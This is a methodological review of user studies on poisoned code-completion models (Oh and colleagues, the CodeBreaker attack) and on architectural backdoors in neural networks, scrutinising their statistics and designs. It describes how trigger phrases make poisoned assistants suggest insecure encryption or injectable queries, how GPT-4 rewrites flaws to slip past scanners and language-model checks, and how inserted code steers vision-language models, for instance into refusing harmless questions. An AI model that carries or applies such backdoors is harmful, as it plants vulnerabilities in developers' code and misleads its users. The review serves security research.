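Both tools used CodeGen, a 6.1-billion-parameter model from 2022, which Oh and colleagues poisoned with a method from Aghakhani and colleagues. The triggers were phrases a developer would naturally use for these tasks, such as "sql query", so participants could detect the attack only from the payload. Participants also faced an attack on every task, far more often than a real victim would.

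### What the developers wrote

Oh and colleagues called an outcome "poisoned" if the developer accepted the insecure suggestion, and "flawed" if the code was vulnerable for some other reason. They scored the encryption key and the encryption mode separately, so each developer had four outcomes.

| Flaw | Group | Poisoned | Flawed | Secure | Vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed encryption key | Generation | 9 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
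| | Completion | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| | No tool | – | 4 | 5 | 44.4% |
| Weak encryption mode | Generation | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| | Completion | 3 | 0 | 7 | 30% |
| | No tool | – | 1 | 8 | 11.1% |
| SQL injection | Generation | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| | Completion | 3 | 5 | 2 | 80% |
| | No tool | – | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Command injection | Generation | 7 | 0 | 3 | 70% |
| | Completion | 3 | 2 | 5 | 50% |
| | No tool | – | 2 | 8 | 20% |

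The encryption rows for the group without a tool add up to nine because one developer failed to finish that task.

The generation group accepted the insecure suggestion in 33 of 40 cases and the completion group in 13 of 40. Survey respondents, however, said they trusted completion tools more. The two samples were different, but the mismatch is a reason not to use stated trust to predict behaviour.

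A more likely explanation than trust is that the completion tool often had no chance to deliver its payload. Most of that group started by searching the web. Five pasted in code they had found, and the tool made no suggestions when someone pasted a complete snippet. Three others retyped code from a web page and tended to ignore the suggestions because they already knew what they wanted to write.

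Oh et al. don't report how often the insecure suggestion appeared on screen, so the completion group's figure depends on both how often people saw it and how often they accepted it. The generation group has a milder version of this problem, because one of its three "secure" results on the lookup task came from a developer, G6, who didn't use the tool for that task.

### What the group without a tool reveals

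Nine of the ten developers without an AI tool wrote a query that was open to SQL injection, the same number as in the generation group. Those in the generation group took their query from the poisoned model, but most of them would probably have written something just as unsafe without it. A 90% acceptance rate on this task therefore isn't evidence that the attack deceived anyone. In the completion group, five of the eight vulnerable queries didn't come from the suggestion.

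The evidence of harm is much stronger for the encryption mode. Eight of ten developers in the generation group used the weak mode, compared with one of nine without a tool, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005, Fisher's exact test). The corresponding p-values are about 0.01 for the fixed key and 0.07 for command injection. In their slides for *ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, the conference version, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2024) accordingly say that the AI tools made insecure code more likely on the encryption and lookup tasks, and leave out the SQL task.

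The control group, which had no tool, also gives a rough idea of how much of the insecure code developers would have written anyway. At its rates, ten developers would produce about 17 vulnerable outcomes across the four flaws. The generation group produced 34, so perhaps half of its vulnerabilities would not have occurred without the tool.

Four of the developers without a tool used the same web page, whose example happened to generate a random key and use a secure mode. Two more used that mode, which the official documentation recommended. On the lookup task, eight developers left a setting at its safe default without considering it. These choices are not evidence that the developers without a tool were more vigilant.

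Even the one secure SQL query in this group was an accident, according to its author, who had changed the code several times to get rid of errors. (The paper is confused about who this was. Its text names developer N2, but its table marks N2's query as vulnerable and N6's as secure. Another passage says that N6 failed the SQL task, in which case all nine working queries were vulnerable.)

In effect, the experiment compared two sources of code to copy. Poisoning an assistant helps an attacker most when the assistant replaces a good source, such as the documentation on encryption, and helps little when developers already write the flaw by habit, as with the SQL query.

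### The missing clean assistant

The experiment had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so it can't separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of using an assistant. An unpoisoned CodeGen might also have sometimes suggested a weak encryption mode, and developers might have accepted that too.

Other studies differ on how much an ordinary assistant affects code security. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues found that participants with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues studied 58 students and found that an assistant increased critical security bugs by at most 10%.

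In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that GitHub Copilot had almost no effect on security. They asked 44 professional developers to complete one Java task with Copilot and another without it, and told them that security would count. None of the working programs was fully secure. On a task that required an encrypted connection, 19 of 22 developers without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it chose an outdated version of the protocol or failed to specify one. Nobody in either group checked that the certificate matched the server's name.

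These results make a clean-assistant group more important, because they are consistent with anything from a negligible effect to a substantial one. The poisoning did reach the participants' code, since 33 of the generation group's 34 vulnerable outcomes came from the poisoned suggestions. But the study can't show how many of those 33 a clean model would also have produced.

### Thirty people and 118 outcomes

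Oh and colleagues used chi-square tests to compare the groups. The test adds up, over all cells of a table, the squared gap between the observed count O and the count E that would be expected if the groups didn't differ:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The paper reports chi-squared statistics of 15.5 for vulnerable code in the three groups and 20.5 for poisoned code in the two groups with tools, both with p below 0.0005. The counts in the results table give the same values. Comparing 34 of 40 outcomes with 24 of 40 and 16 of 38 gives 15.5, and comparing 33 of 40 with 13 of 40 gives 20.5.

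The tests therefore treat 118 outcomes from 30 people as if they came from 118 separate people. One person's outcomes aren't independent, especially for the encryption key and mode, which are parts of the same piece of code. A developer who pastes in one suggestion unread will probably do the same with the next. Seven of the ten people in the generation group accepted all four insecure elements. If their choices had been independent, with the same acceptance rates, only four or five would be expected to do so.

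The usual remedy is to give each person a single score. The generation group accepted an average of 3.3 insecure elements out of four per person, and the completion group accepted 1.3. Randomly shuffling the 20 scores between the two groups would produce a gap at least this large about 0.3% of the time. The evidence still supports a difference between the tools, but less strongly than the published p-value implies.

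The same method gives a p-value of about 0.006 for vulnerable code in the generation group against the group without a tool. For the completion group against the group without a tool it gives 0.25, so the claim that AI tools in general led to more insecure code rests mostly on the generation tool. (Both calculations leave out the developer who failed the encryption task.)

Mousavi and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing each of their two tasks separately, so that every developer counted once in each analysis.

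The estimates would be imprecise even with a correct statistical test, because each group had only ten people. The 80% rate for the weak encryption mode, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%.

### Checking that the code works

The interviews after the experiment suggest that most developers in the generation group checked whether the code's logic made sense, but not whether it was secure. They typed a short request and skimmed the answer. Four of them weren't confident that they understood the code, but they pasted it in, confirmed that the output was right and submitted it.

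Such a check can't catch these payloads, because weak encryption still encrypts and an injectable query still returns the right students. Of the 30 participants, 26 wrote vulnerable code for the SQL task, even though it resembled their daily work and was the task they were most confident about.

C8, one of the security specialists in the completion group, began with a secure encryption mode and then hit an unrelated error. While he was resolving that error, the tool suggested the weak mode and he accepted it. He later accepted the fixed key as well, because he didn't want to work out how long the key had to be. He said of the study, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding."

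Three people in the generation group resisted at least some of the suggestions, for quite different reasons:

- G7, a security specialist, was trying to write secure code throughout. G7 protected the SQL query properly and attempted to generate a random key, but ran into errors and used the fixed one when time grew short.
- G6 replaced the weak encryption mode but kept the fixed key. She avoided the tool on the lookup task because she had noticed that seeing its answer first stopped her from thinking of alternatives.
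- G10 rejected the suggestions on two tasks because he wasn't sure that the tool worked. He said he would happily use its code if he knew it was reliable. He then wrote a fixed key of his own.

Only G7 gave security as a reason. G10's caution would presumably have made him reject good suggestions too.

The score for G7's lookup code is also generous. Oh and colleagues count it as secure because it rejects website names that contain either of two special characters. But the code still contains the poisoned setting, and an attacker could inject a command with characters that the filter doesn't block. Counting the code as insecure would raise the generation group's rate on that task from 70% to 80%.

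The security specialists did no better overall than the other developers. With an AI tool, 25 of their 32 outcomes were vulnerable (78%), compared with 33 of 48 for the rest (69%). The specialists had a lower rate of vulnerable outcomes than the others with the generation tool (75% against 92%) and a higher rate with the completion tool (81% against 46%). Each group had only four specialists, so neither difference is strong evidence. The categories also overlapped. Some specialists knew little about cryptography, and many of the "non-security" developers did related work, building tools for analysing programs.

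### Who noticed the flaw

Oh and colleagues asked participants in the exit interview whether they had noticed the vulnerability in the suggested code, but the paper doesn't report how many said yes. This is a serious omission because readers can't distinguish participants who missed the flaw from those who noticed it and accepted it.

There are hints of both. Most specialists were already familiar with the security issues behind the tasks when the interviewers raised them, and some had sensed that the study was about security. They said they had concentrated on making the program work in the time available. But recognising a problem by name is much easier than spotting it in one's own code, so these answers don't show that the specialists had noticed the problems earlier.

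Mousavi and colleagues came closer to measuring whether developers notice flaws. After each task, they asked developers whether they agreed that their solution was secure. Only 4 of the 44 disagreed on the encrypted connection task, and 7 did on the other, although no program was fully secure. Most of these developers evidently didn't know that their code had a problem. This suggests that developers miss flaws more than they knowingly accept them, though Copilot hadn't been poisoned and the flaws were different.

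### Fourteen sessions with an ordinary assistant

CodeGen could produce a short snippet on request. Newer assistants can write whole projects, edit files and run commands, which leaves developers with more code to check. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues watched 14 professional developers work with one of these newer assistants, Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not been tampered with (*From Preventive to Reactive*, 2026).

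Each developer chose a task close to their usual work, such as adding a feature, starting a new project or fixing a bug. The instructions included nothing about security. Two of the 14 developers caught a security problem that wasn't in the task description.

One of them, P10, did so by reading the code. The task was to let users update their profiles, and the assistant's program accepted whatever user ID came with the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other, P12, fixed a file-upload bug and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The assistant mentioned the risk of denial-of-service attacks, which P12 admitted he hadn't thought of, so strictly speaking only P10 noticed a flaw.

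Two out of 14 is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 43%. This isn't a detection rate in the usual sense, because the assistant wrote different code for each person and Bappy and colleagues don't list the flaws in each session. Six developers, including P10, worked on the profile task. The task description called for the user's device to send the ID, which made P10's flaw more likely. The researchers don't report how many of the other five had the same flaw in their code.

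The setting probably encouraged people to think about security, because each developer was interviewed about it just before the coding session, including about any insecure code they had received from AI tools. Even so, according to most of the paper, none of them mentioned security in their first request to the assistant. (One passage says that 12 of the 14 didn't.) On the other hand, the work had no consequences. One participant, P6, was satisfied with his result for the study but said he wouldn't have been in his actual job.

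Experience was again a poor predictor of who noticed flaws. P10, who had at most two years of professional experience, caught a type of flaw that more senior participants missed.

Explicit instructions seem to help with some flaws. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave freelance developers a password storage task, in most conditions with a version of ChatGPT manipulated to give insecure advice. According to Bappy and colleagues' summary, developers often trusted the insecure suggestions, but security prompts and guidelines reduced that trust. In another password study, *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) found that explicit security instructions could lead developers to secure solutions. Yet the developers in the Copilot study knew security would count and still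 produced no fully secure program. As in the code review experiments by Braz and colleagues, instructions can direct people's attention but can't give them knowledge they lack.

Asking the assistant, as P12 did, takes little effort and can supply some of that knowledge. When Mousavi and colleagues added a request for a security review to the end of their participants' Copilot sessions, Copilot corrected the outdated or missing protocol version in 13 of 14 cases. It fixed the missing check on the server's name in only 42% of cases and did not address several flaws in the other task.

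Asking a poisoned assistant to check its own work may help, because the model may still be able to recognize secure code. Oh and colleagues mention that one developer, G7, got better code out of the poisoned tool by repeatedly asking for a more secure version. This is only one case, and the poisoning wasn't designed to withstand such requests. An attacker who expected them could presumably design poisoning that does.

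## The CodeBreaker study of disguised vulnerabilities

The poisoned assistant in the experiment by Oh and colleagues suggested insecure code in its usual form, so a developer who knew the weak encryption mode could recognise it by name. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, present CodeBreaker, an attack that also disguises the insecure code. They used GPT-4 to rewrite the code so that it does the same thing but mostly evades detection by security scanners and other language models. When they tested the attack on ten people, all ten left the insecure code in their programs, but the study can't show whether the disguise contributed.

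### Two tasks and two models

The participants averaged 5.7 years of programming experience, and half had been paid to program. Six had a security background, meaning a postgraduate degree in security or experience building secure applications. The other four were software developers who had taken cybersecurity courses.

Each participant first used the poisoned model to write part of a web application that fetches a list of product categories from another site and displays it. The model's suggestions contained two disguised flaws. The code handled the page template in a way that can allow cross-site scripting, and it didn't check that the site supplying the list was genuine, so an impostor could supply the data. For the second task, participants used a clean model to write a small chat server.

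Participants typed requests in plain English, read the suggested code in their editor and decided whether to use it. They could search the web but couldn't use other AI tools. Yan and colleagues didn't tell the participants what the study was for or that one model was poisoned. They interviewed the participants afterwards.

The paper doesn't explain how every participant came to see both flaws. In separate tests by Yan and colleagues, models poisoned with the template flaw often left it out even when the trigger was present. One version of the attack produced the flaw in only 24% to 30% of suggestions, and in as few as 8% for a larger model early in training. The results below therefore describe what people do once the insecure code is on their screen, and would overstate how often the whole attack succeeds.

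### Eight, nine or ten out of ten

Yan and colleagues marked each suggestion as either "accepted" or "accepted with minor modifications". No participant rejected a suggestion outright. The paper summarises these marks in three inconsistent ways. Its text says nine of the ten participants accepted at least one of the two flaws, the caption of its results table says all of them accepted the code, and its statistical test uses 8 of 10 for the poisoned model and 7 of 10 for the clean one.

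The marks for each participant explain the first two figures but not the third:

| What counts as acceptance | Poisoned model | Clean model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept the code, with or without small changes | 10 | 10 |
| Kept at least one suggestion unchanged | 9 | 6 |
| Kept the template code unchanged | 7 | 6 |
| Kept the connection code unchanged | 7 | 6 |
| Kept every suggestion unchanged | 5 | 6 |
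| Figures in the statistical test | 8 | 7 |

The chat task had only one suggestion to mark, so the clean model's score can only be 6 or 10, not 7, under any counting rule. The test figures may come from an earlier version of the data or from a counting error.

According to the paper's key, a "minor modification" left the flaw in place, although the key has the same wording for the clean model, which had no planted flaw. Some of these changes may have been unavoidable. In the published screenshot, the suggested code fetches its data from a different website than the one in the task, so anyone who received that version had to edit the address to get the right result. A participant who made that edit made the same security decision as one who pasted the code unchanged.

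P10, the only participant who changed all three suggestions, still kept both flaws. P10 was unhappy with the quality of code from AI assistants in general and concentrated on making the program work.

Judging by what stayed in the final programs, all ten participants accepted the code, a rate of 100% (95% confidence interval 69% to 100%). This is fairly good evidence that most people like these participants would accept the code in this setting.

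### What the two tests could have detected

Yan and colleagues ran two chi-square tests, using the formula that Oh and colleagues used to compare their groups. The first compares acceptance of the two models. If 15 of the 20 decisions were acceptances and the models didn't differ, each model would have 7.5 acceptances and 2.5 refusals. Each observed count is 0.5 away from that:

χ² = 2 × 0.5²/7.5 + 2 × 0.5²/2.5 = 0.267

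The second test compares the four participants without a security background, who all accepted the poisoned code, with the six who had one, of whom five did. The expected numbers of acceptances are 3.6 and 5.4, and the expected numbers of refusals are 0.4 and 0.6:

χ² = 0.4²/3.6 + 0.4²/5.4 + 0.4²/0.4 + 0.4²/0.6 = 0.741

Both values match the paper's, apart from rounding, but the inputs are harder to defend. Eight people accept the poisoned model's code in the first test and nine in the second, although the people and the code are the same. P10 is the only refusal in the second test, but P10's program contained both flaws. If P10 counts as accepting them, nobody refused and there is nothing to test.

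The corresponding p-values are about 0.61 and 0.39. The chi-square approximation is poor when expected counts are this small, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1 for both comparisons.

These tests had almost no chance of finding a difference. For significance, χ² had to exceed 5.024. With the clean model at 7 of 10, acceptance of the poisoned code would have had to fall to 2 of 10 to pass that threshold. A drop to 3 of 10, less than half the clean model's rate, would not have been significant.

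The second test couldn't have found a significant difference, because with only one refusal among ten people, the largest possible χ² is 1.67. The test also compares people with a lot of security training to people with some, since all four in the "non-security" group had taken security courses.

Yan and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold because they were running two tests. This correction lowers the risk of reporting a difference that is due to chance. But it also makes a significant difference harder to find, which favors researchers who hope to find none.

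### No significant difference is not equality

The paper concludes only that there is insufficient evidence of a difference in acceptance. In their conference slides, Yan and colleagues go further and call the two rates "similar".

A high p-value can't support that claim. It means the data would be unsurprising if the rates were equal, but with ten people the same data would also be unsurprising if the rates were far apart. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) notes that about half of scientific papers misreport non-significant results as showing no effect. The mistake is especially easy to make in this field because samples are small. *SoK: I Have the (Developer) Power!* (Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith, 2023) reviewed 54 papers on how developers handle security and found that many of the studies had too few participants to detect even large effects reliably. Only five of the papers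 included any calculation of how likely the study was to detect an effect.

The chi-square test is also the wrong one for these data, because it assumes 20 independent decisions and the study had ten people who each made two. McNemar's test handles such pairs by ignoring everyone who did the same thing both times:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of people who accepted only the poisoned model's code, and c is the number who accepted only the clean model's. Totals of 8 and 7 allow only three combinations of b and c (1 and 0, 2 and 1, or 3 and 2). The exact version of the test gives a p-value of 1 for each. The version that *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found to perform well gives p-values between 0.5 and 0.7. The correct test therefore wouldn't change the conclusion, but it makes the lack of information more obvious, because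 at most five people contribute to the comparison.

### Model, task and order

Every participant used the poisoned model for the web task and then the clean model for the chat server, so even a larger sample couldn't have separated the effect of the model from the effects of the task and the order.

These effects could easily have hidden a real difference. For example, the chat task required participants to set an address and a port number, which would tend to produce small edits whatever they thought of the code. By then, participants were also more used to the assistant and may have been more tired. If they were somewhat warier of the poisoned code, more editing in the chat task could have offset the effect of that wariness.

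Yan and colleagues had each person use both models to account for differences in security awareness. That is sensible, but such a design also has to vary the order of the conditions between participants. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) describe this usual solution in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*. *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018) reports experiments that did this simply. Everyone in each experiment did the same two tasks in the same order, but the two groups received the two conditions in opposite orders. Yan and colleagues could have done the same by giving five people the clean model for the web task and the poisoned one for the chat server.

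### The missing plain version

Even if the order were balanced, the study would compare disguised insecure code with ordinary code from a clean model. To measure the disguise's effect, researchers need a third condition in which people see the same flaws undisguised.

Without it, the simplest explanation of the result is that people accept whatever the assistant suggests. Yan and colleagues come close to saying this when they report that participants copied and pasted the code without reviewing it thoroughly. A disguise can't fool someone who doesn't read the code, so participants who pasted in a disguised flaw unread would presumably have pasted in the plain one too.

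The experiment by Oh and colleagues suggests that many participants would have accepted the flaws without a disguise, since developers using its code-generation tool accepted most of the insecure suggestions, which were undisguised. The people, tasks and flaws differed, so comparing the two studies can't replace a control. But if people accept undisguised flaws about 80% of the time, a disguise can raise acceptance by at most 20 percentage points, and ten participants are far too few to measure that. The CodeBreaker study also lacks a group working without an assistant, like the one that showed how often developers in the earlier experiment wrote the same flaws unaided.

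It is unclear whether the disguise would help against human reviewers. Yan and colleagues designed it to defeat software, and they measure its "stealthiness" by how little the rewriting changes the structure of the code. The original template flaw therefore scores highest, at 1.0 in their slides, compared with 0.88 for the version that evades scanners and 0.75 for the version that evades GPT-4.

A reviewer who knows that the plain code is unsafe might fail to recognise the disguised version, while one who doesn't know might pass the plain code as normal but wonder why the disguised version does a simple job in such a roundabout way. The disguise could therefore make the flaw easier or harder to catch overall, depending on how many reviewers of each kind there are and how closely they read.

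Yan and colleagues write in their abstract that their experiments and user studies validate CodeBreaker's "superiority over existing approaches". The automated tests may support that, but the user study didn't compare CodeBreaker with any other attack. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024), a literature review that covers CodeBreaker, concludes more cautiously that developers often accept insecure suggestions from poisoned models.

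### Separating the disguise from the habit of accepting

A better experiment would prepare three versions of the suggestion for each task, all of which work. One would be secure, one would contain the plain flaw and one the disguised flaw. With three tasks, each person could see every version once:

| Group | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Secure | Plain flaw | Disguised flaw |
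| 2 | Plain flaw | Disguised flaw | Secure |
| 3 | Disguised flaw | Secure | Plain flaw |

Each version appears once in every task and every position, so an easy task or a tired participant affects all three equally. Adding three groups that see the versions in the reverse rotation would prevent any version from always following the same one. *Do RESTful API Design Rules Have an Impact on the Understandability* (2023) used a similar scheme, in which participants worked with both kinds of material but saw only one version of each task.

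The difference in acceptance between the plain and disguised versions would measure the effect of the disguise. The difference between the secure and plain versions would show whether participants reject insecure code at all. If they don't, the disguise can't raise acceptance, and the researchers would need participants who read more carefully.

They could get such participants by asking half the group to check the code for security, since Braz and colleagues found that a similar instruction greatly increased detection. This would also test Yan's advice in Dark Reading's *Researchers Highlight How Poisoned LLMs Can Suggest Vulnerable Code* (2024) that developers should review suggestions for security as well as function. The advice is reasonable, but nobody in the CodeBreaker study seems to have followed it, so the study doesn't show whether a careful review would expose the disguised code.

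If each person reviews all three versions, someone who spots the plain flaw in the first task will be suspicious of the later ones, even after a break. Frattini and colleagues found that software engineering experiments rarely account for such carryover effects in their analysis. Showing each person only one version avoids this problem but requires more people. Detecting a rise in acceptance from 80% for the plain flaw to 95% for the disguised one would take about 75 people per group, for the usual 80% chance of a significant result.

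### What an equivalence test would need

Researchers need an equivalence test to support the claim that people accept disguised flaws as readily as secure code. They first choose a margin, the largest difference in acceptance rates that they would consider unimportant. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases the margin on the smallest effect that would matter. The researchers then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the acceptance rate for disguised code is lower by at least the margin and the other to rule out that it is higher by at least that much. If both succeed, they can call the rates equivalent. In practice, they check that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

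Choosing the margin is a judgement about security. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the disguised code would count as equivalent even if one developer in twelve rejected it because of the flaw. On a large project, one in twelve might be enough to expose the attack, so a defender might want a smaller margin.

The published figures of 8 and 7 out of 10 are far from passing. Treating the two sets of decisions as independent gives a 90% interval for the difference that runs from 21 points lower for the poisoned model to 39 points higher. The count of ten out of ten for both models looks better but is still compatible with about a quarter of developers keeping the clean code and rejecting the poisoned code.

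For a design in which each person sees both versions, the approximate number of participants is

n = 8.6 × s / m²

where m is the margin and s is the share of people who would accept one version but not the other. The 8.6 gives an 80% chance of passing if the true rates are equal. In the CodeBreaker study, three of the ten participants kept either the template code or the chat code unchanged but not both, which suggests a value of about 0.3 for s. A margin of 10 points would then require about 260 people, and a margin of 20 points about 65.

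## Reviewing neural network source code before and after a warning

An architectural backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker writes into the code defining a neural network, rather than training it into the network's weights. In principle, a reviewer could therefore find it by reading the source file.

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, built such a backdoor for image classifiers. It linked the input directly to a late stage of the network, so that a small checkerboard pattern in the image would disrupt the result. After they retrained the network from scratch on a different dataset, the pattern still cut its accuracy to the level of random guessing. Retraining removed the two weight-based backdoors they tested for comparison. Finding an architectural backdoor therefore requires looking at the network's definition, which developers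 often copy from other people's repositories.

Two small studies have tested whether people can spot these backdoors. In both, participants first reviewed code without any mention of backdoors, then looked for suspicious parts after a warning.

### Four files in twenty minutes

In the more recent study, *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) inserted code into vision-language models, which process images and text together. The code checks whether a request contains a chosen word. If it does, the code adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations, which pushes the model towards behaviour the attacker wants, such as refusing harmless questions.

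The participants were 14 machine learning practitioners: ten PhD students, one master's student and three people from industry. Each received four files, a clean and a backdoored version of each of two models. One model, Qwen3-VL, answers questions about images, and the other, BLIP, finds images that match a description. Participants had 15 minutes to choose the version of each model they preferred and give a brief reason. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes to find suspicious lines.

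Before the warning, 8 of the 14 participants preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL file, 10 preferred the backdoored BLIP file, and nobody raised a security concern. After the warning, one participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several flagged harmless parts instead, but Briglia and colleagues don't report how many, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

One detection among 14 people is a detection rate of 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 34%. For BLIP, the interval is from 0% to 23%. Even at the top of these ranges, most reviewers would miss the backdoor. The participants also had an advantage over real reviewers, because the researchers had picked out the relevant files for them.

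The participants had very little time, though. The code inserted into Qwen3-VL was about 19 lines, less than 1.5% of the implementation, so the file must have had more than 1,250 lines. A participant who divided the time equally between the four files would have had to read it at more than five lines a second before the warning and about 17 a second after it. Many of them may never have looked at the inserted lines. The study is good evidence that a quick skim is a poor defence, but five minutes of searching can't establish Briglia and colleagues' broader claim that manual inspection of files is unreliable unless dedicated tools support it.

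Each participant had both the clean file and the altered copy, so an ordinary file-comparison tool would have listed the inserted lines in seconds. The participants worked in a standard code editor, and many editors include such a tool, but the paper doesn't say whether anyone used it or was allowed to. A reviewer with a trusted original should compare the two files, so the study is more relevant to reviewers who don't have one.

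Even a participant who read the right lines had incomplete evidence. The file contains the backdoor's mechanism, but the attacker stores the trigger word and the added numbers with the model's weights. A reviewer who has only the code can see that the model compares its input with some unknown value, and has to ask why.

### What a preference can reveal

Asking people whether a file looks suspicious warns them that something may be wrong with it. Both studies avoided this by asking participants which file they preferred, on the theory that a reviewer who distrusts a file will choose the other one. If nobody notices the backdoor and the files are otherwise equivalent, the choices should split about evenly.

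The choices in the 2026 study are compatible with coin tosses. The chance that 14 tosses split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1,001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.18

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 heads. For 8 of 14 the corresponding probability is 0.79. Pooling the two models gives 18 of 28 and a p-value that is still about 0.18, even if each person's two choices count as independent.

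So the study shows neither that people prefer backdoored code nor that they are indifferent to it. The result for BLIP is consistent with a true preference for the backdoored file anywhere from 42% to 92%, and the result for Qwen3-VL with one from 29% to 82%. The study could have shown that participants avoided a backdoored file only if at most two of the 14 had chosen it. If the backdoor had lowered the true preference to 30%, a sample of this size would have detected the effect only about one time in six.

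A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the preference, but the preference still wouldn't measure suspicion. Someone can notice an odd passage and still choose the file because the rest is tidier, or see the extra code and like it. Participants in the 2026 study gave "apparent feature additions" as one of their reasons. If they meant the inserted code, they had seen the backdoor and considered it an improvement.

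The participants' reasons are more informative than the counts, because none of the 14 people mentioned security. But the researchers asked participants which file they preferred and wanted only a brief answer, so anyone with a mild doubt may not have mentioned it.

### The earlier study

Briglia and colleagues say that they replicated the procedure of Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, and they cite the version published at IEEE S&P in 2025. The two studies do share the same two phases, but they differ in most of the details. These are the main differences, with the earlier study's figures taken from the 2024 preprint:

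| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 11, from one university department | 14, from two university departments and industry |
| Choice before the warning | Between two different networks | Between two versions of the same network |
| Time before the warning | 1 minute per file | 15 minutes for four files |
| Backdoored file preferred | 12 of 36 choices (33%) | 18 of 28 choices (64%) |
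| Time after the warning | 2 minutes per file | 5 minutes for four files |
| Backdoor found after the warning | 11 of 30 attempts (37%) | 1 of 28 attempts (4%) |
| Clean files in which participants flagged something | 10 of 25 (40%) | Not reported |

The preferences in the earlier study are weak evidence of whether participants noticed backdoors, because they were choosing between different networks. They might, for example, prefer a clean ResNet to a backdoored AlexNet because they knew ResNet better. In one of the two pairs where neither network had a backdoor, all ten participants who saw the pair chose the same network, so a unanimous choice doesn't show that people noticed a backdoor. All seven people who saw the backdoored MobileNetV2 chose the clean network paired with it, but three of them had no real preference, and the others mentioned simplicity, coding style or the way one file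 loaded pretrained weights.

Participants preferred the backdoored models in 12 of 36 cases (33%), which Langford and colleagues call surprising. People who noticed nothing and had no other preference would have chosen them about half the time. If anything, the result suggests slight avoidance (p is about 0.07 if the choices are independent), though the differences between the networks could easily explain it.

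Some participants were wary even before the warning. The main reason was that something looked suspicious in four of the 24 choices of a clean network and one of the 12 choices of a backdoored network. The researchers don't say which lines caused the suspicion. It may have been harmless code, since they report that participants either didn't mention the backdoors or dismissed them.

### Where the 37% comes from

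After the warning, each participant in the earlier study examined five files. That makes 55 attempts in total, 30 of them on backdoored files:

| Backdoored network | Attempts | Backdoor found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| SwinTransformer | 6 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 11 |

Langford and colleagues report a detection rate of 37% in the abstract, which matches 11 of the 30 backdoored files, but they give the total number of detections as 10. In the text, they write that participants identified backdoors in "10 out of 55 cases", which is 18%, but the 55 cases include the 25 clean files. They also report a "misidentification rate" of 74%. This matches 29 wrong flags out of 39, so it is a false discovery rate.

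The 37% detection rate depends heavily on the mix of networks reviewed. Participants found the backdoor in 8 of 11 attempts on EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt, but in only 3 of 19 attempts on the other four networks.

The SwinTransformer result is particularly discouraging. Its backdoor used letters from other alphabets that look like an ordinary "x". The code editor highlighted these letters and showed a warning about them, but only one of six people identified the backdoor.

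The mix of backdoors may also explain much of the gap between the two studies. The earlier study's 11 of 30 is far better than the later study's 1 of 28, but without the two easiest networks it drops to 3 of 19, and the remaining gap could be chance (p is about 0.3). Participants in the earlier study also had two minutes for each file after the warning, compared with an average of 75 seconds in the later one.

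Participants flagged something in 40% of the clean files, so they were about as likely to suspect a clean file as to find a real backdoor (37%). These two rates can't be used to calculate d′, because a hit required identifying the backdoor itself, while suspecting any part of a clean file counted as a false alarm. Participants also had little confidence in about half of their correct identifications.

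Some of the false alarms were sensible, however. The most common one was about standard code that downloads pretrained weights from a link. The code wasn't an architectural backdoor, but the weights could contain another kind of backdoor, so a security team might still want reviewers to flag it.

Langford and colleagues describe their results as anecdotal and say that the sample is too small for statistical inference. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) omit these cautions in their survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, and write that "only 37% of professional reviewers" noticed an inserted backdoor. The reviewers were five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates, and the 37% is a share of attempts, not of people. Briglia and colleagues cite both the survey and the original study as evidence that architectural backdoors are hard to detect, although the survey's figure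 for human reviewers comes from the original study.

### Isolating the effect of the warning

A two-phase design compares each participant with themselves, so a difference between the phases can't be due to one group happening to have better reviewers. This is an advantage with only 14 people.

In the 2026 study, the warning wasn't the only thing that changed between the two reviews. Participants had already spent 15 minutes with the files when they heard it. Familiarity with the code may have helped them, while fatigue may have made them less careful. They also had only a third as much time for the second review, and their task changed from choosing a file to looking for suspicious lines. Some of these changes would raise detection and others would lower it, so the study can't isolate the effect of the warning.

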